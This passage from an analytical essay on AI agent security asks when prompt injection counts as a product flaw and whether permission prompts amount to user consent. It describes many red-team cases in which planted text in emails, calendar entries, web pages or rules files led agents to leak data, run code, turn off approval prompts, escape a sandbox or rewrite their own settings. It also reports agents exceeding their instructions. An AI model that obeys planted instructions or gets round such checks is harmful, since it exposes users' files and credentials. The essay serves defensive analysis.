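Thacker decides whether a flaw is a vulnerability by looking for its root cause, whether or not it can be fixed. In the log analyst example, the only root cause is the model's tendency to follow injected instructions, so he says that injection should probably count as a vulnerability in its own right. He advises the developer to improve the prompts, filters and training as far as possible "and accept the risk". The injections he is most willing to call vulnerabilities are therefore those that nobody can fix.

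### The case against disclosing every injection

*There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, an April 2025 post, makes the more radical argument that calling a blocked malicious prompt "fixed" gives defenders false confidence, because another prompt that works will turn up, often on the same day. The label also hides the fact that an agent can do for an attacker anything it can do for its user. The post concludes that the real decision is how much power to give the agent. OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's Computer Use, which both operate a computer on the user's behalf, are among the more powerful and risky agents, and customers have to accept the vendor's choice.

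One proposal is to treat prompt injections like malware. When security firms find a new virus, they share its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file, as quickly as they can, rather than reporting the virus privately to Microsoft as a flaw in Windows. On this view, private disclosure still makes sense for mistakes in an agent's architecture, which a vendor can correct, but privately reporting a successful injection mainly keeps customers from seeing what could go wrong.

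A case from July 2026 supports the complaint about secrecy. Håkon Måløy found that hidden instructions in a document could make Microsoft's Copilot for Word copy them into new documents, which then spread them further. According to Willison, Microsoft had 144 days to work on the problem before publication, but by then no mitigation covered the whole class of attack. Word users had no warning during those months.

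The malware comparison is imperfect, however, because a hash lets defenders recognise a virus without giving anyone the virus, whereas a published prompt is the attack itself. Dziemian and colleagues found a reasonable compromise by releasing their test environment to everyone but publishing only 95 attack texts, none of which had worked on any closed model. Each laboratory received the attacks on its own models, and the British and American AI institutes received the full set.

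The post also gives little support to a vendor that calls injection inherent, declines the report and says nothing. It too describes injection as inherent, and concludes that customers need to hear about it sooner.

### Judging a flaw by its outcome

On a simpler view, a program has a vulnerability if a stranger's email can make it send out private files, whatever the mechanism. Nora's clients lose the same files whether the attacker exploited a language model or a missing check in a mail server. The vendor chose to put a model with known weaknesses in charge of the mailbox, so on this view it is responsible for the leaks they cause, even if it can't fully fix them.

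Superhuman, an email program with an AI assistant, had such a leak in January 2026. Willison reports that a planted message made the assistant submit the contents of dozens of emails, some financial, legal or medical, to an attacker's online form. The company treated the report as a high-priority incident and issued a fix, even though it was still unsettled whether prompt injection is a bug.

This view correctly answers whether Nora has a problem, but it is less useful to the engineer, who needs to know what to change. Taken too far, it would also classify every harmful answer from a model as a security flaw. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compares injection to scams and social engineering. A firm whose clerk falls for a scam doesn't usually conclude that the clerk was defective, but it may well ask why one clerk could send the entire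 client archive to a stranger.

### Nora's assistant, taken apart

In Nora's assistant, the clerk corresponds to the model, which tends to follow instructions in emails, and the archive corresponds to the application, which lets the model run commands and send files while it reads strangers' mail.

Suppose the vendor works only on the tendency and cuts the attack's success rate from 5% to 0.1%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. If a thousand assistants read it, the attacker can expect about 50 victims at the old rate and one at the new rate. Even at the new rate, the chance of at least one victim is about 63% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Nora is much safer, but the attack is still worth sending because email costs almost nothing.

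Suppose the vendor leaves the model alone but changes the application so that the assistant can't run commands or send anything once it has read mail from outside. The files will then stay on the laptop even if the model obeys every planted instruction. David C wants designers to concentrate on such "deterministic" safeguards, which don't depend on a language model's judgement. He repeats a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of the person whose information it is processing. Under this rule, Nora's assistant can't run commands on her laptop while it reads a stranger's email, because the stranger has no right to run them.

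Limiting the assistant's tools cannot stop the planted text from making it leave an urgent message out of its summary, because writing the summary is the assistant's job. Nora's assistant therefore has the same problem as Thacker's log analyst, on a smaller scale. So does any agent that people rely on to tell them what a text contains, which means Thacker's exceptions may be more common than 5%.

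The possible repairs differ in what they leave open and in what they cost Nora.

| Change | What it affects | What an attacker can still try | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the model against known attacks | Tendency | New wordings | Repeated retraining, mostly invisible to Nora |
| Screen incoming text with a filter | Tendency | Text the filter misses | Slower answers and higher running costs |
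| Load images only from listed sites | Route | A listed site that stores data | Missing pictures |
| Visit only addresses Nora supplied | Route | Other ways out | The assistant can't follow links |
| Block commands and sending after reading outside mail | Route | False or incomplete summaries | Nora does the follow-up work herself |

Filters are a weaker fix than they appear. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* explains that a small filtering model may not understand instructions hidden in a puzzle or a role play, while the larger model behind it understands and follows them. A filter as powerful as the main model would slow down every prompt and use more tokens than the original request. Red Hat compares filters to the firewalls that companies put in front of insecure websites. These firewalls are a useful safety net, but they don't replace a secure application.

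A rule about permissions also closes a route only if the software enforces it. OpenAI gives its agents a confirmation policy, a set of written instructions about when to stop and ask the user. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of this policy in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. For the older GPT-5.6 Sol, the policy cut the rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. For GPT-6 Astra, the rate of data leaks was 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it. Because the model decides whether to follow the policy, the policy can influence the model's tendency but does not close a route, even though it looks like an enforced restriction.

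Vendors can also make mistakes when they restrict the routes through which data can leak. Superhuman had restricted where images could come from, but its list of permitted sites included a Google domain whose online forms store any data sent to them. Anthropic had limited Claude's web tool to addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, but it also let the tool follow links in pages it had already fetched. The researcher Ayush Paul used a trail of such links to extract a user's name, home city and employer, and Anthropic removed the tool's permission to follow links in fetched pages. In both cases, engineers could change a specific rule and check whether the leak had stopped. These were product defects by almost any definition, and engineers could fix them without making the model harder to fool.

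Some route repairs take little work and barely limit the agent. TechRepublic reports that OpenAI's automated attacker got an AI-run vending machine in the company's office to offer an item worth more than $100 for 50 cents. A few lines of ordinary code could refuse any price below a set minimum. Lowering the model's privileges, however, would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents", as the person who proposed it acknowledged, according to The Record. Many people buy an agent to act on incoming mail, for instance by filing an invoice or answering a customer, and the rule would stop it from doing most of this.

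The April 2025 post is right that vendors trade power against risk, but the trade is about which routes to leave open. If a researcher reports that planted text can send files out of Nora's laptop, the answer that all models are vulnerable to injection is true but irrelevant, because the vendor can close that route and needs to explain why it hasn't. It may have a good reason, but that reason will be about usefulness, and leaving the route open will be the vendor's own decision.

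### How often the model obeys

Unlike an attack route, which is either open or closed, an agent's susceptibility to attack is measured as a rate, and laboratories now publish many of these rates. In the competition, attacks succeeded in 4.82% of attempts against agents using tools such as email and shopping services, 3.13% against agents operating a screen, and 2.51% against coding agents. For every model, the number of successful attacks rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, so attackers kept finding attacks that worked.

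When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had originally worked against, the attacks succeeded again at least half the time. An attack that has succeeded once may therefore meet OpenAI's 50% rule for bounty reports even though most attempts fail. The organisers also reran 44 attacks that had worked against Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model, and between 44% and 81% of them succeeded against each of the other models.

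The security firm Gray Swan has since turned attacks from its competitions into a fixed benchmark of about 1,800 attacks, which both Anthropic and OpenAI use. Anthropic also reports results from Shade, a Gray Swan tool that improves its attacks by learning from failed ones. The table lists the newer results alongside an older one for Claude Opus 4.6, which VentureBeat took from that model's February 2026 system card.

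| Model | Test | Success per attempt | After repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen | 17.8% | 78.6% by the 200th |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Gray Swan benchmark | 0.1% | 1.0% within 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan benchmark | Not stated | 27.0% within 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan benchmark | Not stated | 8.5% within 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Newest Shade attacker, coding | 56.87% | 38 of 40 scenarios within 200 |

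The two results for Fable 5.1 differ so much because the benchmark uses attacks written against other models, while Gray Swan trained the Shade attacker on the same 40 coding scenarios used to test the model. Anthropic considers the Shade test far more favorable to the attacker than real life, where the target is unfamiliar and repeated failures may attract attention. The Shade result is still a useful warning about low scores, such as that of Opus 4.6, which resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test in February. Anthropic itself writes that fixed sets of known attacks can create "a false sense of security".

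Safeguards around the model reduce the problem without removing it. Anthropic's probes, which inspect material from tools before the model acts on it, reduced the Shade attacker's success rate from 56.87% to 12.80% of attempts, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. In a separate browser test that combined the probes with a second check on the agent's actions, no attack succeeded in any of 110 scenarios.

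All the successful Shade attacks on Fable 5.1 in that coding test went through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which receives a request when a filter for dangerous cyber requests intervenes. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. This is a good result for the new model, but a customer whose files leaked would hardly care which model had leaked them. The switch between models is part of the product, and the vendor can change when it happens.

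OpenAI's internal tests show how far training can reduce the tendency. The company reports that GPT-6 Astra failed to resist 0.21% of indirect attacks, compared with 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol. One known technique had worked more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. TechRepublic notes that such figures measure attempts in a test, not the probability of a break-in at a customer's office. They still weaken the claim that a vendor can do nothing about the tendency. If an update made Nora's assistant ten times as likely to obey strangers' emails, "inherent to language models" would be a poor explanation for the change, because the previous version was also a language model.

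### What a complete fix would mean

David C tells organisations to expect some residual risk and to beware of any product whose seller claims it can "stop" prompt injection. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he writes, it "may not be a good use case for LLMs". That is a possible answer to the log analyst, though few vendors are likely to say this about their own product.

OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". In the same post, it announced a security update for the agent in its Atlas browser. OpenAI's automated attacker had planted an email that made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had only asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI trained a new version of the model against such attacks and gave it to all Atlas users. The company evidently considers it consistent to fix particular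 weaknesses while expecting prompt injection to persist, and it is, just as browser makers have issued security updates for decades without promising that the updates would end.

Anthropic has sounded more confident. In August 2026 it made auto mode the default for most Claude Code plans. In this mode, a classifier blocks actions that look dangerous. An outside firm, Trajectory Labs, had tested three Claude models in auto mode with 72 injection scenarios, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. An Anthropic employee suggested that the announcement should have been titled "defeating the lethal trifecta". The trifecta is Willison's term for an agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Willison replied that he would love to believe it but wanted more independent confirmation.

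Less than three weeks later, Johann Rehberger reported an attack on Claude Code in auto mode that worked about 80% of the time. The agent downloaded an archive and ran code that silently loaded a malicious file from it. In a few runs the agent detected the malware and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked it from doing so. A reader pointed out that this was not strictly prompt injection, since the agent had never followed planted instructions, and Willison agreed. A vendor that had promised to fix only "prompt injection" could have closed the report for that reason, even though the malware was still running on the user's machine. Rehberger recommended running the agent in an isolated environment with limited network access and no passwords or keys within reach.

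OpenAI offers a partial remedy of this kind in ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, which reached personal accounts in June 2026. It limits outgoing network requests that could carry data to an attacker, but planted text can still distort an answer. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, called the mode "not meant for everyone" because it makes the product less useful, and recommended it to people at elevated risk. Willison welcomed it but inferred that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect users against a determined attacker. To keep the assistant more capable, OpenAI leaves most users exposed to a risk of data theft that it knows how to reduce, including users who have never heard of Lockdown Mode.

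## Warnings and permission prompts as grounds for accepted risk

A vendor that leaves a known danger in an agent can often point to a moment when the user agreed to it. The user may have installed an extension, dismissed a warning, marked a folder as trusted, or approved a single action when prompted. Nora did something similar when she let her assistant run commands. She chose freely, but people can click a button without knowing what may follow, and some of the buttons vendors rely on come with very little information.

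### Claude Desktop Extensions and the calendar entry

Claude Desktop, Anthropic's app for personal computers, can use other programs on the machine through extensions. Each extension contains an MCP server, a small program that gives the model tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. Users can install an extension with one click, as they would in a browser. Chrome runs its extensions in a sandbox, which blocks direct access to the rest of the computer, but Claude Desktop's extensions run outside a sandbox with the user's full privileges, so they can read files, run commands and use stored credentials.

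In February 2026 the security firm LayerX showed that a Google Calendar entry could lead Claude to run code on a user's machine. LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* describes an entry that contained visible, plainly worded instructions to download some code and run it. When the user asked Claude to check the latest events and "take care of it", Claude read the entry and passed the instructions to an extension that can run commands, and the downloaded code ran without any confirmation prompt.

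Anthropic declined to fix the zero-click flaw that LayerX described in Claude Desktop Extensions. It told Infosecurity Magazine, in *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*, that the flaw "falls outside our current threat model" because users choose which servers to run and grant them permissions. A spokesperson added that the attack works only on a user who has installed these tools and "granted permission to run them without prompts", a condition that LayerX's account omits. On Anthropic's account, then, no prompt appeared because the user had already chosen not to see one. The company made a broader version of the argument in CSO Online's *Anthropic's DXT poses "critical RCE vulnerability" by running with full system privileges* (2026), saying that the security boundary "is defined by the user's configuration choices" and the system's existing security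 controls.

This argument is fairly strong. An operating system lets its owner install a program that can delete every file on the disk, and nobody reports that as a vulnerability. Anthropic asks users to be as careful with MCP servers as with any other third-party software. Roy Ben Alta, who runs an AI company, told CSO Online that the purpose of an agent is to chain actions, and that the remedy is for companies to control which extensions their staff install.

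Roy Paz, the LayerX researcher, called it a catch-22 that users must give these tools deep access to sensitive data to benefit from them, but vendors don't consider themselves responsible if that data leaks. He wants a "shared responsibility" model that sets out who secures which layer. He told CSO Online that he had tried Perplexity's Comet, OpenAI's Atlas and Microsoft's Copilot, and that all three ask permission before going beyond the user's explicit instruction. If he is right, agents don't have to work the way Claude's extensions do. Rock Lambros, who heads the security firm RockCyber, pointed out that Anthropic had already built a sandbox for Claude Code.

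The comparison with third-party software also leaves out the attacker. Someone who installs a program that runs commands expects to be the one giving them. In LayerX's attack, the extension worked as designed, but the commands came from the person who wrote the calendar entry, whom the user had not approved.

News reports cited a CVSS score of 10.0, the highest possible, which Paz told Infosecurity Magazine he had assigned himself using versions 3.0 and 4.0 of the standard. A 10 generally means that the attacker needs no special conditions and no action by the victim. This attack works only if the victim has an extension that can run commands, has let it run without prompts, and asks Claude to act on the calendar. As with EchoLeak, the attack is called "zero-click" even though the victim must type a request. The danger is serious, but the maximum score probably overstates it.

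### Google Antigravity's warnings

Google released Antigravity, a program for writing code with AI agents, on 18 November 2025. It shows new users a warning about data theft and then offers them recommended settings. *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*, by the security firm PromptArmor, explains that these settings let the agent decide when a person should review its plans and which commands need approval. PromptArmor's researchers clicked "next" to accept the settings, then asked the agent for help with a web guide that contained planted text in tiny print. The agent collected credentials and code from the project and sent them to an outside address.

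Two protections failed. A setting barred the agent from reading the credentials file, but the agent printed the file with a terminal command. A list of permitted websites should have blocked the outside address, but Google's default list included a service that lets anyone record incoming requests. The user could have watched the agent and stopped it, but PromptArmor thought this unlikely because one of Antigravity's main features lets people run several agents at once, mostly in the background.

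PromptArmor didn't report the attack privately because Google had already said it knew about such risks. The two entries on Google's page of known issues for Antigravity covered data theft through planted instructions and planted instructions that make the agent run commands. The second applied only if the user had left automatic execution on. If it is off, Google asks researchers to file a report. This distinction is sensible because a user who turns the setting off has asked to be consulted, and running a command anyway violates that request. Willison (2025), in *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*, noted that the listed issues earned no bounty even though Google was working to fix them.

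Johann Rehberger published five weaknesses in Google's Antigravity in the same week. In Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, he writes that several came from Windsurf, whose code Google had licensed, and that he had reported them to Windsurf in May. One of the five was that Antigravity had no approval step for MCP tools, so once a user had added a tool, planted text could make the agent use it without asking.

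*Forced Descent* (2025), from the security firm Mindgard, describes a flaw in how Google's Antigravity handles a project's rules file, which holds standing instructions that the agent reads with every message. A malicious rules file could make the agent change Antigravity's global settings so that the attacker's code ran every time the program started, even after the user had removed and reinstalled Antigravity. The attack worked with automatic execution off and every other setting at its strictest, and the agent did not ask for confirmation. Google still closed the report within two days as "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)", saying it already knew about the issue. Mindgard objected, and Google reopened the report the same day. Four days later Google said it had filed a bug with the product team, though its first impression was that the flaw did not deserve a reward.

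Google's best defence would have been the trust dialog. Before the agent works in a folder, Antigravity asks whether the user trusts the people who wrote its contents, and a user who says yes has arguably agreed that the agent may follow the folder's rules. Mindgard replied that trust in one project should not affect every later session, including sessions with no project open. It also argued that the user had no real choice, because the agent didn't work without trust, which made trust "effectively the entry point to the product". Google built Antigravity on Microsoft's editor Visual Studio Code, which stays usable if the user declines. In Antigravity, the chat window kept showing that the agent was loading.

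Antigravity also had a Secure Mode, which restricted network access, kept the agent from writing outside the project folder and ran commands in a sandbox. *Prompt Injection leads to RCE and Sandbox Escape in Antigravity* (Lisichkin, 2026) reported that planted text could bypass these restrictions through the agent's file search tool. Secure Mode checked shell commands, and the search tool didn't count as one, so an attacker could use it to run a program. Google accepted the report in January 2026, fixed the flaw on 28 February and paid a bounty in March. Lisichkin's firm, Pillar Security, published the details in April. Google could hardly have argued that users had accepted this risk when they had turned on the strictest protection it offered.

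### When an attack gets around the question

The Secure Mode flaw and LayerX's calendar entry both let a stranger run code on someone's computer, yet Google fixed the first and Anthropic declined to fix the second. The two decisions suggest that vendors treat an attack as a product defect when it defeats the step at which a person is supposed to agree, but not when the harm comes after the person has agreed.

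Amazon's decisions on Strands Agents Tools, a package of ready-made tools for building agents, fit the first half of this rule. One tool asks the operator for approval before running Python code, a step Amazon calls a human consent gate. According to AWS's advisory *CVE-2026-78379* (2026), a crafted prompt could make the agent pass a setting that turned off the approval request. Amazon released a fixed version in which only the operator can change that setting. Amazon scored the flaw 9.2 under CVSS 4.0 and 8.1 under version 3.1, as listed in GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*.

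Three weeks earlier, AWS's *CVE-2026-18733* (2026) had reported nearly the same mistake in the package's tool for operating system commands. In both tools, the model could decide whether anyone was asked to approve its actions, even though an attacker may be steering it. AWS's *CVE-2026-9255* (2026), issued in May, describes a third bypass, in which someone with local access could make the command-line version of Amazon's coding agent Kiro run commands without the user's approval.

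The desktop version of Kiro asks the user before it runs a command or fetches an unfamiliar web page. *When the AI Edits Its Own Trust Boundary* (Fishbein, 2026) describes a page that looked like ordinary documentation but contained hidden text. The user approved only the fetch, but the hidden text then made Kiro edit the file that lists which tool programs it should start, and Kiro started the attacker's program. In some cases a pop-up asked the user to approve the changed settings, but Kiro loaded them whatever the user answered.

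Fishbein writes that the attack worked within one or two attempts. In the demonstration, the user told Kiro to fetch the page "and follow the instructions", a slightly riskier request than asking for a summary, but someone looking at the visible page would have expected instructions about an ordinary programming tool. Amazon said in April 2026 that it had fixed the flaw, and by the time Fishbein posted in July, it had decided not to issue a CVE identifier. Rehberger had found a related flaw a year before. Embrace The Red's *AWS Kiro* recommended that Kiro not write files to disk without the developer's approval, and Amazon fixed that flaw within about three weeks, also without a CVE.

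OpenAI's builder for ChatGPT workspace agents had a similar flaw. Normally an employee describes the agent she wants, connects accounts such as Outlook and decides which actions need her approval. Zenity Labs found that a link could contain the whole description. When a logged-in employee clicked it, the builder started work at once, attached accounts she had connected earlier, set Outlook to "Never ask" and put the agent live on a schedule. The attacker could then email it tasks. The description included an instruction to turn off approval prompts, so none appeared. Zenity reported the flaw on 4 June 2026, and OpenAI fixed it four days later. Zenity made it public on 23 July in *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026).

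| Case | What the user had agreed to | What the attack did | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop Extensions | Running tools without prompts | Ran code from a calendar entry | Declined |
| Antigravity, default settings | Letting the agent decide when to ask | Sent out credentials and code | Known issue, no bounty, fix planned |
| Antigravity, rules file | Trusting one folder | Ran code at every start | Declined, then reopened |
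| Antigravity, Secure Mode | The strictest settings | Ran a program through file search | Fixed, with a bounty |
| Strands Agents Tools | Being asked before code runs | Switched the question off | Fixed, with an advisory and CVE |
| Kiro | Fetching one web page | Changed settings and ran code | Fixed, no CVE |
| ChatGPT agent builder | Connecting accounts earlier | Built an agent with approvals off | Fixed in four days |

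The cases fit the first half of the rule well. Whenever an attack bypassed a working permission prompt or a strict setting, the vendor fixed the flaw or at least, after Mindgard objected, passed it to the product team. Anthropic seems to apply the same standard to Claude Code, since it is working on a general fix for commands that bypass the approval prompts.

Vendors evidently have some freedom to decide how much risk a user has accepted with an earlier click. Google planned to fix the known issues in Antigravity although users had seen a warning about them. AWS (2025) described an attack on Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant, that required the developer to accept a suggestion containing the harmful command. Amazon could have treated this as consent, but it changed the product so that such commands need a separate confirmation. GitHub, by contrast, relied on the user's earlier decision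 to trust the folder when it responded to Tenable.

The rule also favors products that ask for permission less often, because it counts a flaw as a defect only if the flaw bypasses a permission prompt. Strands Agents Tools had a consent prompt, and Amazon had to publish an advisory when it failed. Antigravity had no such prompt for MCP tools, so under this rule an attack through one of them was not a defect. It would be wrong to reward a vendor for leaving out the prompt, since users are no safer without it.

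### Whether the user knew the danger

A click counts as informed acceptance of a risk only if the user knows the specific danger, can tell what she is approving, and could refuse and still have a useful product.

Google explained the danger better than Anthropic did. Antigravity's trust dialog warns that the agent may take "unsafe actions based on the files' content" and that the result can be data theft or data loss. A developer who read this and went ahead has a weak complaint if a malicious file then leaks her code. Mindgard objected that the wording was far too narrow for a flaw that lets an attacker run any code every time Antigravity starts. The dialog doesn't help Google there, because a developer who reads a warning about lost data has not accepted the risk of a permanent back door.

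In its reply to LayerX, Anthropic describes what users did but says little about what they knew. Like Nora, users of an extension that runs commands may well not know that the commands can come from a stranger's message. Anthropic's advice to treat the servers like other third-party software doesn't cover this, because a careful user could check the extension, find nothing malicious in it, and still lose her files because of the calendar entry.

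Better information may not make people more careful, either. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Those who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. The survey can't show why, but perhaps heavy users both hear about more incidents and have more prompts to get through. Whatever the reason, a vendor can't assume that someone who has read about the danger will look for it in each prompt.

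### Whether the user could refuse

Anthropic's position is much stronger here. Users of Claude Desktop are exposed to LayerX's attack only if they install a command-running extension, turn off its permission prompts and connect a calendar. They can decline any of these and still have a useful product, though each choice has some drawback.

Antigravity's users could turn off automatic execution and approve commands one at a time, as Rehberger recommended, but they couldn't use the agent without agreeing to trust the folder. Since developers often open code written by strangers, many would have had to choose between declaring trust they didn't feel and not using the product. Their agreement would show that they wanted to use Antigravity, but would be weak evidence that they trusted whoever wrote the code.

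Keeping the prompts on can also be disruptive, sometimes so much that users can't realistically be expected to do it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, a setting had approved the agent's actions automatically. The paper explains that some users accept the risk of such a setting because they would otherwise face hundreds of prompts per session. Anthropic can fairly say that LayerX's hypothetical victim chose to run tools without prompts, but how free that choice was depends on how often the prompts would have interrupted her.

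### What an approval prompt shows

The user in LayerX's case approved a tool in advance, when the calendar entry might not have existed yet, so she could not have known which commands the tool would later run. Antigravity's trust dialog has the same problem because it covers a whole folder. Rehberger showed that an attacker can write instructions in characters that are invisible on screen but that Google's Gemini models read and follow. Even a developer who inspected every file might therefore approve instructions she had never seen.

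*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in a commercial product. The researchers, from IBM Research, tested two proprietary agent systems in 2025, including an assistant that helps developers deal with bug reports on GitHub. The assistant started work when a project's owner tagged a report. An outsider could hide instructions in a report so that GitHub's normal view didn't display them, and the owner would tag what looked like an ordinary bug. The assistant read the raw text and followed the hidden instructions, which in the test let the attackers run commands on the company's servers.

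When the researchers asked the development team what protections it had built, the team answered that users who tag a report are "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". The test contradicts this argument, because the owner could not see the instructions she was supposedly agreeing to. Most of the damage was also to the company's own servers, so by this reasoning a customer had accepted a risk on the company's behalf without either of them knowing. Eykholt and colleagues conclude that user approval "is not a reliable security boundary".

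A prompt for each action should work better, because the user at least sees the command, though often not its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found uninformative prompts in 31 of its 290 reports. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it also approves whatever code the script contains. Kiro's users had an even harder task, because the prompt to fetch a page was accurate and they had every reason to approve it. The harmful steps came afterwards, either without a prompt or with one whose answer made no difference.

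The prompts in these cases mostly fail as evidence of what users accepted. Anthropic can show that its users were able to refuse, and Google can show that its users received a partial warning, but neither company can show that users recognised the harmful action when they agreed.

### Approval fatigue

Even an accurate and readable prompt helps only if someone reads it. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research, mostly outside software development, which found that people don't always understand the permission requests they see and pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it. Among developers in the survey who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. The survey relied on volunteers describing their own habits, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

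Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of permission prompts and called the result "approval fatigue". By August 2026 the figure had reached 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless and should be approved. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks. They do push back when they have a proposal they can judge, although many of those rejections probably concern quality rather than safety.

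Anthropic commissioned an experiment in which a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers. They knew they were taking part in a coding study, but not which behaviour it was measuring. At one point in each session, the text of a permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts.

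The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, which may have made them careless. They also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic had an interest in a low number, since it published the result in a post explaining why it was replacing the prompts. Still, the true rate would have to be far higher than 13.6% for the prompts to count as a safeguard. Claude Code's documentation makes users responsible for reviewing commands before approving them, but Anthropic's experiment suggests that most users won't notice a dangerous one.

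Many users turn off some or all permission prompts. Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking. Many of these rules cover a whole programming language, such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything. Someone who writes a rule for Python probably means to allow their own scripts, but the rule also allows a script that an attacker has planted. A quarter of interactive sessions start with all permission checks bypassed.

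All of this evidence comes from people who work with code. If Nora's assistant showed her a command and asked whether to run it, she would be even less able to judge it than the testers were, and by the fiftieth newsletter she would very likely be clicking "allow" before she finished reading. Her vendor could add such a prompt in a week and would then have a record that she approved every command, including those that carried out a theft.

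### Letting software approve

Anthropic's remedy is auto mode, which leaves most of these decisions to a classifier. The classifier blocked 89% of the commands in the experiment, and this rate didn't fall as sessions grew longer. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions, and users of the two modes may differ in other ways, but the result is consistent with the experiment.

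The classifier also makes errors about what the user has consented to. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. Anthropic found that the classifier had usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the user's words as covering the action. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" some proposed changes hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic warns that auto mode may be less safe for someone who reviews every action carefully.

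Anthropic's rules for the classifier define consent more narrowly than its reply to LayerX did. They treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and by default they block code copied from outside sources. Under these rules, "take care of it" would not authorise Claude to download and run a program on instructions in a calendar entry. Anthropic could answer that the classifier errs on the side of caution, and that LayerX's user had explicitly turned the prompts off. But the company can clearly distinguish permission to use a tool from permission for a particular action. In October 2026 it announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps. If the classifier also covers desktop extensions, it should block the kind of action that Anthropic had declined to treat as a flaw.

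Auto mode also weakens the argument from consent. When the classifier lets a harmful action through, the user hasn't approved that action, so the vendor can cite only her choice of mode. But for many users auto mode is now the default, introduced with a notice. Anthropic does require more from the user for a few actions. For example, the classifier should never approve sending secrets to an outside address, so a user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. She then understands what she is accepting much better than someone who has just clicked "allow" for the fiftieth time.

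## Who must fix a flaw in shared agent software

Nora's vendor probably did not write all of the assistant it sold her. Makers of agents commonly use shared code to connect the model to its tools. If a product built on that code turns out to be unsafe, the code's maintainers may blame the vendor for using it carelessly, while the vendor may say it used the code as supplied.

The biggest dispute of this kind is over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard behind Claude Desktop's extensions. Anthropic released it in November 2024. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted it, and Anthropic donated it to the Linux Foundation in December 2025, according to VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*. In January 2026, the security firm OX Security told Anthropic that MCP's local mode could let outsiders run commands on other people's machines. Anthropic replied that the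 behaviour was expected.

### How local mode starts a tool

An MCP server can run on a distant machine or on the same machine as the agent. The local mode is STDIO, short for standard input and output, the basic channels through which programs on one computer exchange text. It works in five steps:

1. Someone writes a configuration entry that contains a command, for example one that starts a calendar tool.
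2. The agent application passes the command to an MCP software kit, ready-made code that developers build into their products.
3. The kit has the operating system run the command with the application's own privileges.
4. The kit waits for the new program to reply in MCP's format.
5. If a reply comes, the model can use the tool. Otherwise the kit returns an error, but the command has already run.

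CSO Online's *RCE by design* explains that the kit does not check whether the command would start an MCP server. If the command were to delete a folder, the kit would delete it and then return a connection error.

If Nora writes the entry herself, this is harmless because she can already run any command on her own laptop. She might install a bad program by mistake, but she could do that without MCP. The Agentic AI Foundation says MCP was designed for this setting, where a single application such as Claude Desktop talks to a process on the same machine.

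Now suppose her vendor offers the assistant as a website and lets customers add tools on a settings page. A customer types a command, and the vendor's server runs it. A malicious customer may then be able to read everyone else's mail. The kit works as it did on Nora's laptop, but the person who wrote the configuration no longer owns the machine. The same problem can arise on the laptop if the assistant can edit its own configuration, because instructions on a stranger's web page could lead it to add an entry.

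### What OX Security found

OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* sorts the cases into four groups by how an outsider's command reaches the software development kit. OX began the research in November 2025 and published it on 15 April 2026, after sending affected projects more than 30 private reports. It also ran commands on six live services with paying customers.

The simplest route is an open settings page. LangFlow, an IBM-owned tool for building AI workflows, lets users enter the command for a local server, and it gives a session token to anyone who requests one. OX found more than 915 LangFlow copies on the public internet. Bisheng, another AI platform, requires an account, but anyone can register one.

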